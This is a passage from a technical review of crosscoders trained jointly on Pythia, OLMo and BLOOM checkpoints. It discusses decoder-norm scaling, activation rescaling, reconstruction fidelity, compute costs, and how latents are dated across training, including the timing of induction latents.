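The sum of norms, the combined norm and the tanh penalty all preserve this invariance, because each depends on the activation multiplied by the decoder norms. The gate of Ge and colleagues also preserves it, because it applies the threshold to the contribution. A penalty on the activations alone or a threshold on the pre-activation alone would depend on the arbitrary scale. For example, a latent below such a threshold could pass it after the rescaling.

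The loss therefore does not determine whether a latent's highest decoder norm is 0.1 or 10, which depends on the initialization and the course of training. Rescaling a latent does preserve the ratios between its norms at different checkpoints. Because the checkpoints share one code, the same factor has to apply to all of the latent's decoder vectors, and changing only the one for step 2,000 would change the reconstruction there. The past-tense latent's norm is 50 times as large at the end as at step 256, whatever scale the crosscoder uses. He and colleagues conclude that a trajectory's shape is meaningful but its height is not, so they divide each trajectory by its maximum before classifying it.

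### Activations of different sizes

The reconstruction error is in the units of the activations, so checkpoints with larger activations contribute more to the loss. Suppose the vectors at a late checkpoint are four times as long as those at an early one, and the average squared distance from the mean vector is 1,600 at the late checkpoint and 100 at the early one. Explaining one more percentage point of the variance then lowers the loss by 16 at the late checkpoint but only by 1 at the early one, so training would use most of the dictionary for the late checkpoint.

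Unequal activation sizes across checkpoints can also distort the decoder norms. The squared error grows with the square of the activations' length, while an L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty matters less where activations are large. For example, a feature might make up the same share of the activations at an early and a late checkpoint, with best-fitting decoder norms of 0.1 and 0.4. With λ = 0.4, training reduces the early norm to 0 and the late norm to 0.2, so the feature would wrongly look new at the late checkpoint.

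The usual solution is to rescale the activations at each source before training. Lindsey et al. normalised each layer separately so that all layers would contribute comparably to the loss. The code of *crosscoder model diff replication*, an open-source reproduction of their two-model comparison, scales each model's activations to an average length of √d, where d is the number of entries in each activation vector. He et al. subtract the average row of the readout at each checkpoint and divide by the root mean square of the resulting entries, which makes the average squared length equal to d. They store both quantities to convert reconstructions back to the model's own units.

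In the two studies on activations, neither Ge and colleagues nor Bayazit and colleagues mention rescaling in their descriptions of crosscoder training. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software library from Ge's group, supports an activation scale, but the published crosscoders may not have used one. The main settings of Bayazit and colleagues, including the learning rate, the L1 coefficient and the initial decoder norm, match those of the open-source reproduction, so they may have adopted its rescaling too.

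A change in the overall size of the activations moves the norms of all latents in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why some latents fade while others grow. It could contribute to a change that most latents show at once, such as the dip around step 128, when latents that exist from initialization weaken together and then recover. If Ge and colleagues did not rescale each checkpoint, part of that dip could reflect smaller activations overall.

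After rescaling, however, a decoder norm measures a feature's size relative to the model's activations, not its absolute size. If a feature's vector stays the same length while the activations double, its rescaled norm falls by half. Rescaling also gives the earliest checkpoints, where the model has learned very little, the same weight in the loss as the final one.

### Initialization and training settings

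| Setting | Ge et al., Pythia-160M | Ge et al., Pythia-6.9B | Bayazit et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | JumpReLU with decoder norm | JumpReLU with decoder norm | ReLU |
| Penalty | tanh with frequency term | tanh with frequency term | L1 |
| Penalty coefficient λ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Number of latents | 6,144 to 98,304 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
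| Tokens per batch | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Initial threshold | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Learning rate for thresholds, relative to the rest | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |
| Initial decoder norm | Chosen by search | Chosen by search | 0.08 |

Both groups use the Adam optimizer. The coefficients 0.3 and 2 are not comparable, because one multiplies penalties that cannot exceed 1 before the extra frequency penalty, and the other multiplies lengths in the units of the activations. With 800 million training tokens, each of Ge and colleagues' crosscoders receives about 390,000 updates, while each of Bayazit and colleagues' receives about 98,000.

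Ge and colleagues initialize the decoders for all 32 checkpoints with the same matrix, and each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. Each latent therefore starts out reading and writing the same direction at every checkpoint, so any later difference between its decoder vectors comes from training. With independent random initialization, each latent would start with 32 unrelated directions, and training would first have to align them.

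The initial decoder norm also needs attention in this setup. The encoder and decoder vectors start with the same length, so a latent's initial contributions scale with the square of that length. They also scale with the number of checkpoints, because the encoder sums a term from each one. If the activations lie along similar directions, the same initial norm produces contributions about 11 times as large with 32 checkpoints as with three. A norm that works well for three checkpoints may therefore work badly for 32. Ge and colleagues search for the norm that gives the lowest loss before training begins.

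Ge and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 10% of steps and lower it over another 20%. Bayazit and colleagues raise the L1 coefficient from zero to 2 over the first 5% of training. He and colleagues also phase in their penalty, over the first 5% or 10%. Applying the full penalty from the first step could push latents to zero before they learn directions that help the reconstruction.

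## What joint training costs in fidelity and compute

Existing comparisons find that joint training worsens reconstruction little or not at all, but none of them matches all the relevant conditions. Some loss would be expected, because a joint crosscoder uses one set of latents for every checkpoint, while a separate SAE can fit all its latents to a single checkpoint. It is more certain that joint training needs extra memory and computation.

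### Joint crosscoders and separate SAEs on activations

Ge and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each Pythia checkpoint and compared its reconstruction with the crosscoder's. Explained variance and L0 were similar at every checkpoint. For the final checkpoint, they also compared the two methods at several levels of sparsity, and the crosscoder had a slightly better trade-off between explained variance and L0. They plot these results but do not state the size of the advantage.

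The SAEs had the same number of latents and the same training settings as the crosscoder, but different parameter counts and inputs. The crosscoder computes its code from activations at all 32 checkpoints, while an SAE computes its code from a single activation vector. This may be why the crosscoder can outperform the SAEs. Two features with similar directions at the final checkpoint are hard to tell apart there, but the crosscoder can also use an earlier checkpoint where their directions differ more.

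Identical settings can also favour one of the methods. *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, posted on Hugging Face by matteohe, gives an extreme example from the dictionaries for Pythia-160M's readout. A sparsity coefficient of 0.3 worked well with the JumpReLU gate. With another gate, it left only 12 latents active per input, and the dictionary explained 21% of the variance. Lowering the coefficient to 0.05 raised this to 83%, with 654 active latents. The SAEs of Ge and colleagues use the same gate and penalty as the crosscoder, so they are unlikely to be so badly tuned. But the crosscoder's advantage is slight, and a separate search for the best SAE settings might have reversed it.

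The comparison also leaves out added loss, so it does not show whether the two reconstructions preserve the model's predictions equally well.

### How much loss the reconstructions add

Bayazit and colleagues measured added loss for all their crosscoders. Each crosscoder has 16,384 latents, and the figures are averages over three random seeds. The third column lists the added loss in nats at each checkpoint, in order.

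| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens | Added loss | Dead latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 0.00, 0.07 | 9 | 88 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 0.05, 0.18 | 1 | 214 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 0.15, 0.48 | 9 | 190 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 | 19 | 215 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0.08, 0.20 | 0 | 184 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 0.14, 0.21 | 0 | 227 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3T | 0.16, 0.35 | 425 | 182 |
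| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3T | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 | 101 | 225 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B | 0.10, 0.20 | 6 | 211 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B | 0.14, 0.29 | 8 | 112 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 0.18, 0.18 | 12 | 96 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 | 19 | 118 |

Of the 27 values for added loss, 17 are below 0.2, but the largest are 0.54 and 0.48 for Pythia's final checkpoint and 0.43 for OLMo's. Bayazit and colleagues fairly summarize the loss as mostly below 0.2, but their figure of about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training understates the largest values. In the triplets, the reconstruction lowers the probability of the correct next token at the final checkpoint to 58% of its original value in Pythia, 65% in OLMo and 80% in BLOOM. The final checkpoint is often the one of most interest, and an error of this size also limits later tests of what each latent does.

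The low added loss at early checkpoints is weak evidence of good reconstruction. As Bayazit and colleagues point out, a model with little training already has a high loss, so a poor reconstruction has less room to raise it. After 128 million tokens, Pythia-1B gets almost nothing useful from context, and a poor reconstruction of its middle layer could leave its predictions nearly unchanged. It would help to compare the added loss with the increase in loss from replacing every activation vector with the average one. Suppose this replacement raises the loss by 0.5 nats at an early checkpoint and 5 nats at the end. Added losses of 0.07 and 0.54 would then be 14% and 11% of those increases, so the early reconstruction would be slightly worse in relative terms.

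The table includes no single-checkpoint SAEs for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the added loss comes from joint training. It does show that the added loss grows when a third checkpoint joins a pair. Adding the 1B checkpoint to Pythia's 4B and 286B pair raised the added loss from 0.15 to 0.16 at 4B and from 0.48 to 0.54 at 286B, even though L0 rose from 190 to 215. In the other two models, adding an early checkpoint raised it by 0.02 at the middle checkpoint and by 0.04 to 0.08 at the last.

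Adding a late checkpoint had the opposite effect. When the 286B checkpoint was added to Pythia's 1B and 4B pair, the added loss fell from 0.05 to 0.03 at 1B and from 0.18 to 0.16 at 4B, with almost the same L0. It also fell at both earlier checkpoints in OLMo and BLOOM, with the largest drop at BLOOM's 55B checkpoint, from 0.29 to 0.20. This may be because the late model's activations carry clearer information about which properties are present in the text, and the shared encoder can use it for every checkpoint. A third checkpoint therefore seems to reduce fidelity somewhat at the end of training and improve it slightly earlier. Most of these differences are a few hundredths of a nat, and without the spread between seeds it is hard to know how reliable the smallest are.

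Dead latents are rare except in crosscoders that include OLMo's final checkpoint. The crosscoder trained on the 33B-token and 3T-token checkpoints has 425, or 2.6% of its dictionary, and the one trained on the triplet has 101. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to the large difference in training between the checkpoints. The ratio of token counts can't be the whole explanation, because it is about 92 for this pair and 72 for Pythia's 4B and 286B checkpoints, whose crosscoder has only nine dead latents.

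The number of dead latents also depends on how "dead" is defined. Bayazit and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never activates on a validation sample of about 120,000 tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would have an 89% chance of being counted as dead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, uses a window of 10 million training tokens, in which the same latent would almost certainly activate. For the readout, He and colleagues set the limit at one activation per million combinations of a vocabulary token and a checkpoint. Pythia-160M has about 1.6 million such combinations, so two activations are enough for a latent to count as alive. None of their main dictionaries has dead latents.

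### The trade-off in dictionaries for the readout

He et al. provide the most detailed figures on joint and separate training, although their dictionaries reconstruct the rows of the readout instead of activations. For Pythia-160M, they fitted joint dictionaries to 32 checkpoints, a separate SAE to each checkpoint, and several more to the final checkpoint. The table gives the scores from matteohe's release.

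| Dictionary | Latents | Sparsity coefficient | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 8,192 | 0.3 | 0.776 | 203 |
| Joint | 8,192 | 0.4 | 0.748 | 160 |
| Joint | 8,192 | 1.0 | 0.632 | 58 |
| Joint | 8,192 | 1.35 | 0.582 | 38 |
| Joint | 8,192 | 1.8 | 0.528 | 23 |
| Joint | 24,576 | 0.3 | 0.920 | 286 |
| 32 separate SAEs | 8,192 | 0.3 | 0.729 to 0.824 | 924 to 1,150 |
| SAE, final checkpoint | 8,192 | 0.05 | 0.799 | 1,084 |
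| SAE, final checkpoint | 32,768 | 0.05 | 0.926 | 3,410 |

Averaged over the 32 checkpoints, the separate SAEs explain 0.774 of the variance with about 1,040 active latents, and the joint dictionary of the same width explains 0.776 with 203, about a fifth as many. At individual checkpoints, its explained variance stays within 0.1 of the separate SAEs'.

Joint training looks better than separate training in these figures, but the SAEs are a weak baseline. Each row of Pythia-160M's readout has 768 entries, so 768 fixed directions are enough to reconstruct every row exactly. An SAE that uses about 1,000 latents per row and still misses around a fifth of the variance is far from a good sparse description. The results also depend on the SAE's settings. Of the two SAEs with 8,192 latents for the final checkpoint, the one trained with a coefficient of 0.3 explains 0.824 of the variance with 924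 active latents. The other, trained with a coefficient of 0.05 and a differently scaled penalty, explains less of the variance with more active latents. The SAEs also had only 100 passes over the vocabulary, compared with 300 for the joint dictionaries, so they might have become sparser with more training.

The difference in L0 limits the comparison most. A dictionary can usually explain more variance when it uses more latents. For the joint dictionaries in the table, raising the sparsity coefficient from 0.4 to 1.8 cuts L0 from 160 to 23 and explained variance from 0.748 to 0.528. A fair test would compare joint and separate dictionaries at the same L0, but there is no separate SAE near 200 active latents. The explained variance of such an SAE could be well below 0.776, or above it with better settings.

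Wider dictionaries fit considerably better. With a coefficient of 0.3, going from 8,192 to 24,576 latents raises explained variance from 0.776 to 0.920 in Pythia-160M and from 0.628 to 0.861 in Pythia-1B. L0 also rises, from 203 to 286 in Pythia-160M and from 374 to 517 in Pythia-1B, but a smaller share of the dictionary is active. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the same best-fitting directions for every row, would need roughly 1,360 to 1,660 components to match the wider Pythia-1B dictionary.

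Two other dictionaries in the release help separate the effect of the number of checkpoints from the effect of their range. A Pythia-160M dictionary with 16 checkpoints explains 0.773 of the variance with an L0 of 216, almost the same as the version with 32. The extra checkpoints may make little difference here because many of the early ones are nearly identical. The separate SAEs have the same explained variance and L0, to the precision given, at all nine checkpoints from step 0 to step 128. A Pythia-1B dictionary with 32 checkpoints from a narrower range, apparently the one that starts at step 256, explains 0.884 of the variance with an L0 of 264, while the dictionary that includes initialization explains 0.861 with an L0 of 517. Random weights have no sparse structure, so the earliest checkpoints probably account for much of the higher L0.

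### Fit to the training data and to omitted checkpoints

He and colleagues calculated explained variance on the same rows they used for training, which matters because their dictionaries are large compared with the data. Pythia-160M's readout has 50,304 rows of 768 entries at each of 32 checkpoints, or 1.24 billion numbers, and the dictionary with 24,576 latents has 1.21 billion parameters. The dictionary can't just store the data, because it has to rebuild each row from a few hundred latents. But the explained variance of 0.920 measures fit to the training rows and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish that the dictionary would work on new ones.

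They also tested eight omitted checkpoints to see whether the dictionary fit only the 32 checkpoints it was trained on. For each omitted checkpoint, they interpolated between the encoders and decoders of neighboring trained checkpoints, using the logarithm of the training step. For step 10,000, for example, this gives a weight of about 76% to step 9,000 and 24% to step 14,000. In Pythia-160M, the interpolated encoders and decoders fit almost as well as the trained ones and clearly better than PCA with 50 components.

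This test is fairly easy, however, because the code for each token still includes its rows at all 32 training checkpoints, among them the two neighbours. In Pythia-160M, interpolating the original rows directly, without any dictionary, gave a better reconstruction. The result rules out a sharp failure between the later checkpoints, but much of the success comes from the readout changing smoothly there.

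A reconstructed readout can also predict poorly even when the dictionary explains most of the variance. He and colleagues passed the model's hidden states through the original and reconstructed readouts on 16,352 tokens of English, Russian and Chinese. At the final checkpoint, reconstruction added 0.23 nats of loss for the main Pythia-1B dictionary and 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B. For the Pythia-160M dictionary with 8,192 latents, which explains 0.776 of the variance, it added 3.758 nats, reducing the probability of the correct token to about 2% of its original value. This reconstruction preserved the general pattern of scores across the vocabulary but got their scale wrong, and the scale determines how confident the predictions are. Even the two better dictionaries changed the model's top prediction about 30% of the time.

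### Parameters, memory and computing time

Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder matrix, with one entry for every combination of a latent and a dimension of the activation vector. The largest crosscoder of Ge and colleagues has 98,304 latents for activations of 768 dimensions at 32 checkpoints, which gives

98,304 × 768 × 2 × 32 ≈ 4.8 billion parameters

The crosscoder has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, the model it describes. An SAE with the same number of latents for one checkpoint has 151 million parameters. Biases and thresholds add very little.

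Training takes more memory than storing the parameters alone, because each parameter also needs a gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. In 32-bit precision, the parameter and these three values take 16 bytes in total.

| Dictionary | Checkpoints | Parameters | Memory for parameters, gradients and Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Pythia-160M, 98,304 latents | 1 | 151 million | 2.4 GB |
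| Crosscoder, Pythia-160M, 98,304 latents | 32 | 4.8 billion | 77 GB |
| Crosscoder, Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 latents | 32 | 8.6 billion | 137 GB |
| Crosscoder, Pythia-1B, 16,384 latents | 3 | 201 million | 3.2 GB |

Thirty-two separate SAEs have as many parameters in total as the joint crosscoder. But a researcher can train the SAEs one at a time on a small processor and add another checkpoint later without changing the rest. The joint crosscoder has to process all its checkpoints together, and adding a new one properly means retraining the whole crosscoder.

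Storing the activations for 800 million tokens from 32 checkpoints at 16-bit precision would take about 39 terabytes for Pythia-160M and about 210 terabytes for Pythia-6.9B. Researchers can compute the activations during training instead, but then they have to run all 32 checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues divide the work among processors by checkpoint. With eight processors, each would handle four checkpoints, holding only their encoders and decoders and reading only their activations. Each processor computes its part of the pre-activations, and the processors then add their parts. This requires exchanging one number per latent for every token, or about 200 million numbers for a batch of 2,048 tokens and 98,304 latents. Dividing the work this way spreads the memory over several processors without reducing the total.

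He and colleagues applied the same method to Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, using four graphics processors (GPUs). Each fit took four to eight hours, or 16 to 32 GPU-hours. Their dictionaries have as many parameters as the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder in the table, but fitting them requires only the rows of the readout and no activations from a text corpus.

Small crosscoders need much less compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate six hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints and 12 for a triplet. At that rate, training crosscoders on three pairs and one triplet for each of three models, with three seeds, would take about 270 GPU-hours. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters, and suggest processing each checkpoint separately and combining the results step by step.

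### What to check before relying on a joint dictionary

Readers should check explained variance, L0 and added loss at each checkpoint, because an average can hide a poor fit at one of them. The main Pythia-1B dictionary of He and colleagues explains 0.861 of the variance overall but only 0.755 at step 116,000. A change in a latent at that step could come from the poor fit rather than from the model. If the fit varies a lot around the step where a latent first appears, additional evidence is needed to date it.

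Separate SAEs are a useful baseline only if their range of L0 values includes the crosscoder's and their settings and training time are chosen for them. All scores should come from held-out text. Added loss should appear next to the loss from replacing the activations with something simple, such as the average activation vector, so that early and late checkpoints are comparable.

The size of the sample used to count dead latents matters as much as the count. A latent that is active only at early checkpoints is not dead in the dictionary as a whole, so it also helps to report how many latents are in use at each checkpoint. Results from several seeds show whether the scores are stable, but similar scores don't show whether the dictionaries contain the same latents. For example, the five joint dictionaries with 8,192 latents in matteohe's release all explain between 0.776 and 0.777 of the variance,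 but they may or may not contain the same latents.

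## Dating a latent by its decoder norms

The sparsity penalty shortens a latent's decoder vector at checkpoints where the latent contributes little to reconstructing the model's activations. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the decoder norm as a measure of how strongly the model represents a feature at that point in training. The method needs no labelled text or further training, so it can date every latent in a large dictionary at once.

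### Onset, peak and lifetime

One dates a latent by dividing its decoder norm at each checkpoint by the largest of those norms. Lindsey and colleagues plotted latents this way across a model's layers to make them easier to compare by eye. Ge and colleagues used the same plot with checkpoints in place of layers.

Three numbers summarise the resulting curve. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the rescaled norm passes a chosen threshold, and the peak is the checkpoint at which it reaches 1. The lifetime is the number of checkpoints at which it lies above the threshold. Here is an invented latent with six checkpoints:

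| Step | Decoder norm | Rescaled norm | Above 0.3? | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.020 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.12 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.280 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 21,000 | 0.400 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 143,000 | 0.320 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.3, the onset is step 2,000 and the lifetime is four checkpoints, while a threshold of 0.5 gives an onset of step 5,000 and a lifetime of three checkpoints. The decoder norm peaks at step 21,000, about ten times the earlier onset step. All these dates describe the same smooth curve, so a claim that a feature "appears" at some step means little without the definition and threshold used.

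The threshold has no natural value. Ge and colleagues use 0.3 for lifetimes, while He and colleagues, in their study of the readout, count a latent as alive where its norm is at least half its maximum.

Dividing by the maximum also makes the onset depend on the latent's later norms. Suppose the invented latent had kept growing and ended with a norm of 0.64 instead of 0.32. Its rescaled norms would be 0.22 at step 2,000, 0.44 at step 5,000 and 0.63 at step 21,000. The onset would move from step 2,000 to step 5,000 at the lower threshold, and from step 5,000 to step 21,000 at the higher one, even though early training was the same. Latents that grow throughout training therefore tend to get later onsets than latents that level off, even if both start to form at the same time.

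The rescaling is still necessary. The checkpoints share one code, so the ratios between a latent's norms are meaningful, but the overall scale of the norms is arbitrary. Comparing the strength of two latents therefore requires their activations as well as their norms.

The published lifetimes should be read with this rescaling in mind. Ge and colleagues plot rescaled norms, but their formula for lifetime uses the norms without rescaling. Taken literally, the formula would give the invented latent a lifetime of two checkpoints, or zero if its norms were half as large. The threshold of 0.3 only makes sense for rescaled norms, so anyone repeating the analysis should use those.

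### The relative decoder norm

A dictionary with two or three checkpoints has too few points for a useful curve. Researchers can use the relative decoder norm instead. For two checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues give it as

R = ‖D₂ᵢ‖ / (‖D₁ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂ᵢ‖)

where D₁ᵢ and D₂ᵢ are the decoder vectors of latent i at the earlier and the later checkpoint. A value near 0 means that the latent belongs mainly to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 that it belongs mainly to the later one, and 0.5 that the norms are equal. The arbitrary scale cancels out, so there is no need to rescale first. At R = 0.7, the later norm is 2.3 times the earlier one, and at R = 0.9 it is nine times as large.

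Lindsey and colleagues first used this measure to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The values formed three clear groups, one for each model and one for shared latents, so the exact cut-offs hardly mattered. In another experiment, they compared activations before and after one component of a single model. They called latents with values between 0.3 and 0.7 "stable" and noted that this range was arbitrary.

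Pretraining checkpoints may not separate so neatly, since many latents grow gradually. For the invented latent, the values are:

| Checkpoints compared | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|
| Steps 512 and 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Steps 1,000 and 5,000 | 0.85 |
| Steps 2,000 and 143,000 | 0.70 |
| Steps 5,000 and 143,000 | 0.53 |

The value for steps 512 and 1,000 is just outside the "stable" range, which suggests that the latent is new at step 1,000, but its norm there is only 12% of its peak. The relative norm shows at which of two checkpoints a latent is stronger, but the latent may be weak at both. In the third row, the latent is at the edge of the range, so a slightly different cut-off would change its label from "stable" to "new".

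With more checkpoints, the same calculation divides each norm by the sum of the norms at all checkpoints. For example, a latent with equal norms at three checkpoints has a value of one third at each.

### Checking decoder norms with linear probes

So far, the argument for using decoder norms relies on how the penalty should behave. Ge and colleagues also tested it with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector and converts it into a probability:

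p = sigmoid(w · xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at checkpoint t, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each probe predicts, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a given crosscoder latent is active on the token. Ge and colleagues trained these probes at each checkpoint for every latent in a 6,144-latent dictionary for Pythia-160M, using 100 million tokens. A low error means that a linear readout of the checkpoint's activations is enough to tell when the latent is active.

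If decoder norms measure the strength of a feature, the error should be low where the norm is high. For each latent, Ge and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two across checkpoints. The mean was −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The relationship is therefore strong for most latents, but not all. Since no correlation can be below −1, which is only 0.133 from the mean, a standard deviation of 0.153 means that some latents must have correlations weaker than about −0.71.

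This is good evidence that the norms follow something real in the activations. If the crosscoder assigned long decoder vectors to checkpoints roughly at random, the correlation would be near zero. But the labels for the probes come from the crosscoder itself, which limits the test in several ways.

The probes cannot show that a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. A latent that responds to a meaningless mixture of tokens could pass the test if its activity is easier to predict at checkpoints where its decoder norm is high.

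The labels also depend on all 32 checkpoints. Suppose the model represents plural nouns in general at step 512 and later represents only plural subjects. A latent that follows the later version would be hard to predict from the activations at step 512. The feature would then seem to be missing at that step by both the norm and the probe, although the model already had an earlier form of it.

Part of the correlation may also come from how the crosscoder is constructed. A checkpoint that contributes a lot to a latent's pre-activation will be good at predicting when the latent is active. The decoder norm is probably often large at those same checkpoints, because the encoders start out as transposes of the decoders.

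A correlation over 32 checkpoints provides little evidence about exact dates. If a latent's norm is near zero before step 1,000 and high from step 2,000 on, and the probe error falls at about the same time, the correlation will be strong even if the two change at different steps in between. The test supports using norms to distinguish absent latents from established ones more than it supports any particular threshold for dating them.

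Labels from outside the crosscoder would make the test more independent. For example, a researcher could mark plural nouns with a grammatical tagger, train probes on those labels at each checkpoint, and compare the results with the norms of a latent for plural nouns. Ge and colleagues did not do this. They also ran their check only on their smallest dictionary, while most of their results for Pythia-160M come from one 16 times as large.

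### Two common trajectories in Pythia

Ge and colleagues plotted 50 randomly chosen latents from each of two dictionaries, one with 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and one with 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. Most of the latents follow one of two patterns.

Initialization latents have a substantial decoder norm at step 0, before any training. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually over the rest of the run. Emergent latents start with almost no norm. Most begin to form around step 1,000, when the directions of most latents also turn sharply. Their norms peak at many different points afterwards. A few emergent latents appear only late in training.

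Earlier research had suggested that a model's loss falls through a series of sudden changes, each linked to a new mechanism. Ge and colleagues wanted to know whether single features appear abruptly enough to be the building blocks of such changes. They measured the time from each latent's first emergence to its peak and found that some latents form gradually and others abruptly. The later checkpoints are much further apart, so a late jump that looks as abrupt on the plot as an early one may have taken many times as many steps.

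Most emergent latents, once formed, stay above the lifetime threshold for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This may sound like a modest figure, but it is close to the maximum. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that appears at step 1,000 can last for at most 66% of them:

| First checkpoint above the threshold | Longest possible lifetime | Share of the 32 checkpoints | Share of training steps |
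|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 2,000 | 20 | 63% | 99% |
| Step 3,000 | 19 | 59% | 98% |
| Step 14,000 | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| Step 47,000 | 8 | 25% | 67% |

If the 60% refers to all 32 checkpoints, a lifetime above 60% means at least 20 checkpoints. An emergent latent can reach that only if it passes the threshold by step 2,000 and then stays above it at nearly every later checkpoint. The result would therefore imply that most emergent latents form early and rarely disappear afterwards. Because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, reporting the share of remaining checkpoints or steps for which each latent survives would be clearer.

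A latent can weaken considerably and still count as present, even at 31% of its peak decoder norm. Temporal splitting, by contrast, can shorten measured lifetimes because it divides one lasting concept among several latents.

Ge and colleagues do not report what share of latents follows each pattern, and such shares may depend heavily on the dictionary. He and colleagues found that they do for the readout of Pythia-160M. In dictionaries with 8,192 latents, raising the sparsity coefficient from 0.3 to 1.8 increased the share of latents that persist throughout training from less than 1% to 83%. Across all their Pythia dictionaries, the median peak ranged from step 0 to step 8,000. Dictionaries that differed only in their random seed agreed to within about one percentage point and one checkpoint. Agreement between seeds therefore does not show that a typical date reflects the model rather than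 the settings. The readout differs from a middle layer, but the dictionaries for both use the same kind of gate and penalty.

### What a latent at step 0 represents

A latent can exist at step 0 simply because each token has its own random vector. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the public checkpoint from step 0. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except the input and output embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, instead of one fixed vector per token.

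Heap and colleagues then measured how easy the latents were to explain, using 100 random latents per SAE. A language model read passages on which a latent was active and wrote a short description of the latent. It then received passages with some tokens highlighted and judged, from the description, whether the highlighting matched the latent's activity.

Random models often scored close to trained models, while the control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained models was larger in the smallest Pythia models than in Pythia-6.9B. Explained variance and other reconstruction measures also tended to be more similar between trained and random models than between either and the control.

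The latents of trained and random models differed, however, in how widely their activity spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to depend less on single tokens. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so most of their latents seem to respond to one token or a few.

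Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why random models have such latents. The input may already have a sparse structure, since each token is absent from most positions, and random layers may preserve it. Random layers may also make their input sparser. They found some support for both in small artificial examples and left open which matters more. They stress that their results do not rule out that SAEs find something learned in trained models.

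For joint crosscoders, this suggests that most initialization latents record which token is present. Linear probes would not distinguish these latents from learned features, because a common token's identity is easy to read from an untrained model's activations. Clear descriptions would not distinguish them either, because latents in random models can also have clear descriptions.

A latent's description may also apply better to later checkpoints than to step 0. All checkpoints share the same latent activations, so a latent's top-activating passages are the same for the whole run. Suppose a latent activates on the word "bank", most strongly in passages about finance. At step 0, its decoder vector may only help reconstruct the random vector for "bank", while the distinction between financial and river banks comes entirely from later checkpoints.

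Reporting the entropy of initialization latents, as Heap and colleagues do for SAEs, would therefore help. If nearly all of these latents each respond to a single token, their slow decline after step 128 could mean that token identity makes up a smaller part of the middle-layer activations as the model learns to represent other things. An initialization latent that responds to many different words would be more surprising and deserve a closer look.

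### When previous-token and induction latents appear

Two well-known types of latent let us compare these dates with other research. A previous-token latent responds to the word before the current one. For example, it might be active on whatever follows "of". An induction latent responds to repetition. If a text mentions Marie Curie twice, the latent might be active on the second "Marie", where it helps the model predict "Curie", but not on the first.

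Ge and colleagues searched for both types in their Pythia-6.9B dictionary by applying simple rules to the 20 passages that activate each latent most strongly. A latent counted as a previous-token latent if the preceding token was the same in more than 80% of cases and no single token accounted for more than 30% of the tokens on which the latent was active. It counted as an induction latent if it was active on at least 20 repetitions but not on the first occurrence. They also looked for context-sensitive latents, which are active on long stretches of certain passages but rarely elsewhere.

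| Type of latent | When most appear | In tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 | 2 to 10 billion |
| Induction and context-sensitive | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 | 21 to 210 billion |

The order makes sense because induction depends on previous-token information. To recognise a repetition, the model must represent which token came before each earlier one.

The dates for induction are much later than those from studies of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads, which do this kind of copying, form abruptly in the same short period when models get much better at using earlier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts that period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, equivalent to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. *Which Attention Heads Matter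 for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each and found induction heads from around step 1,000. The heads' scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly.

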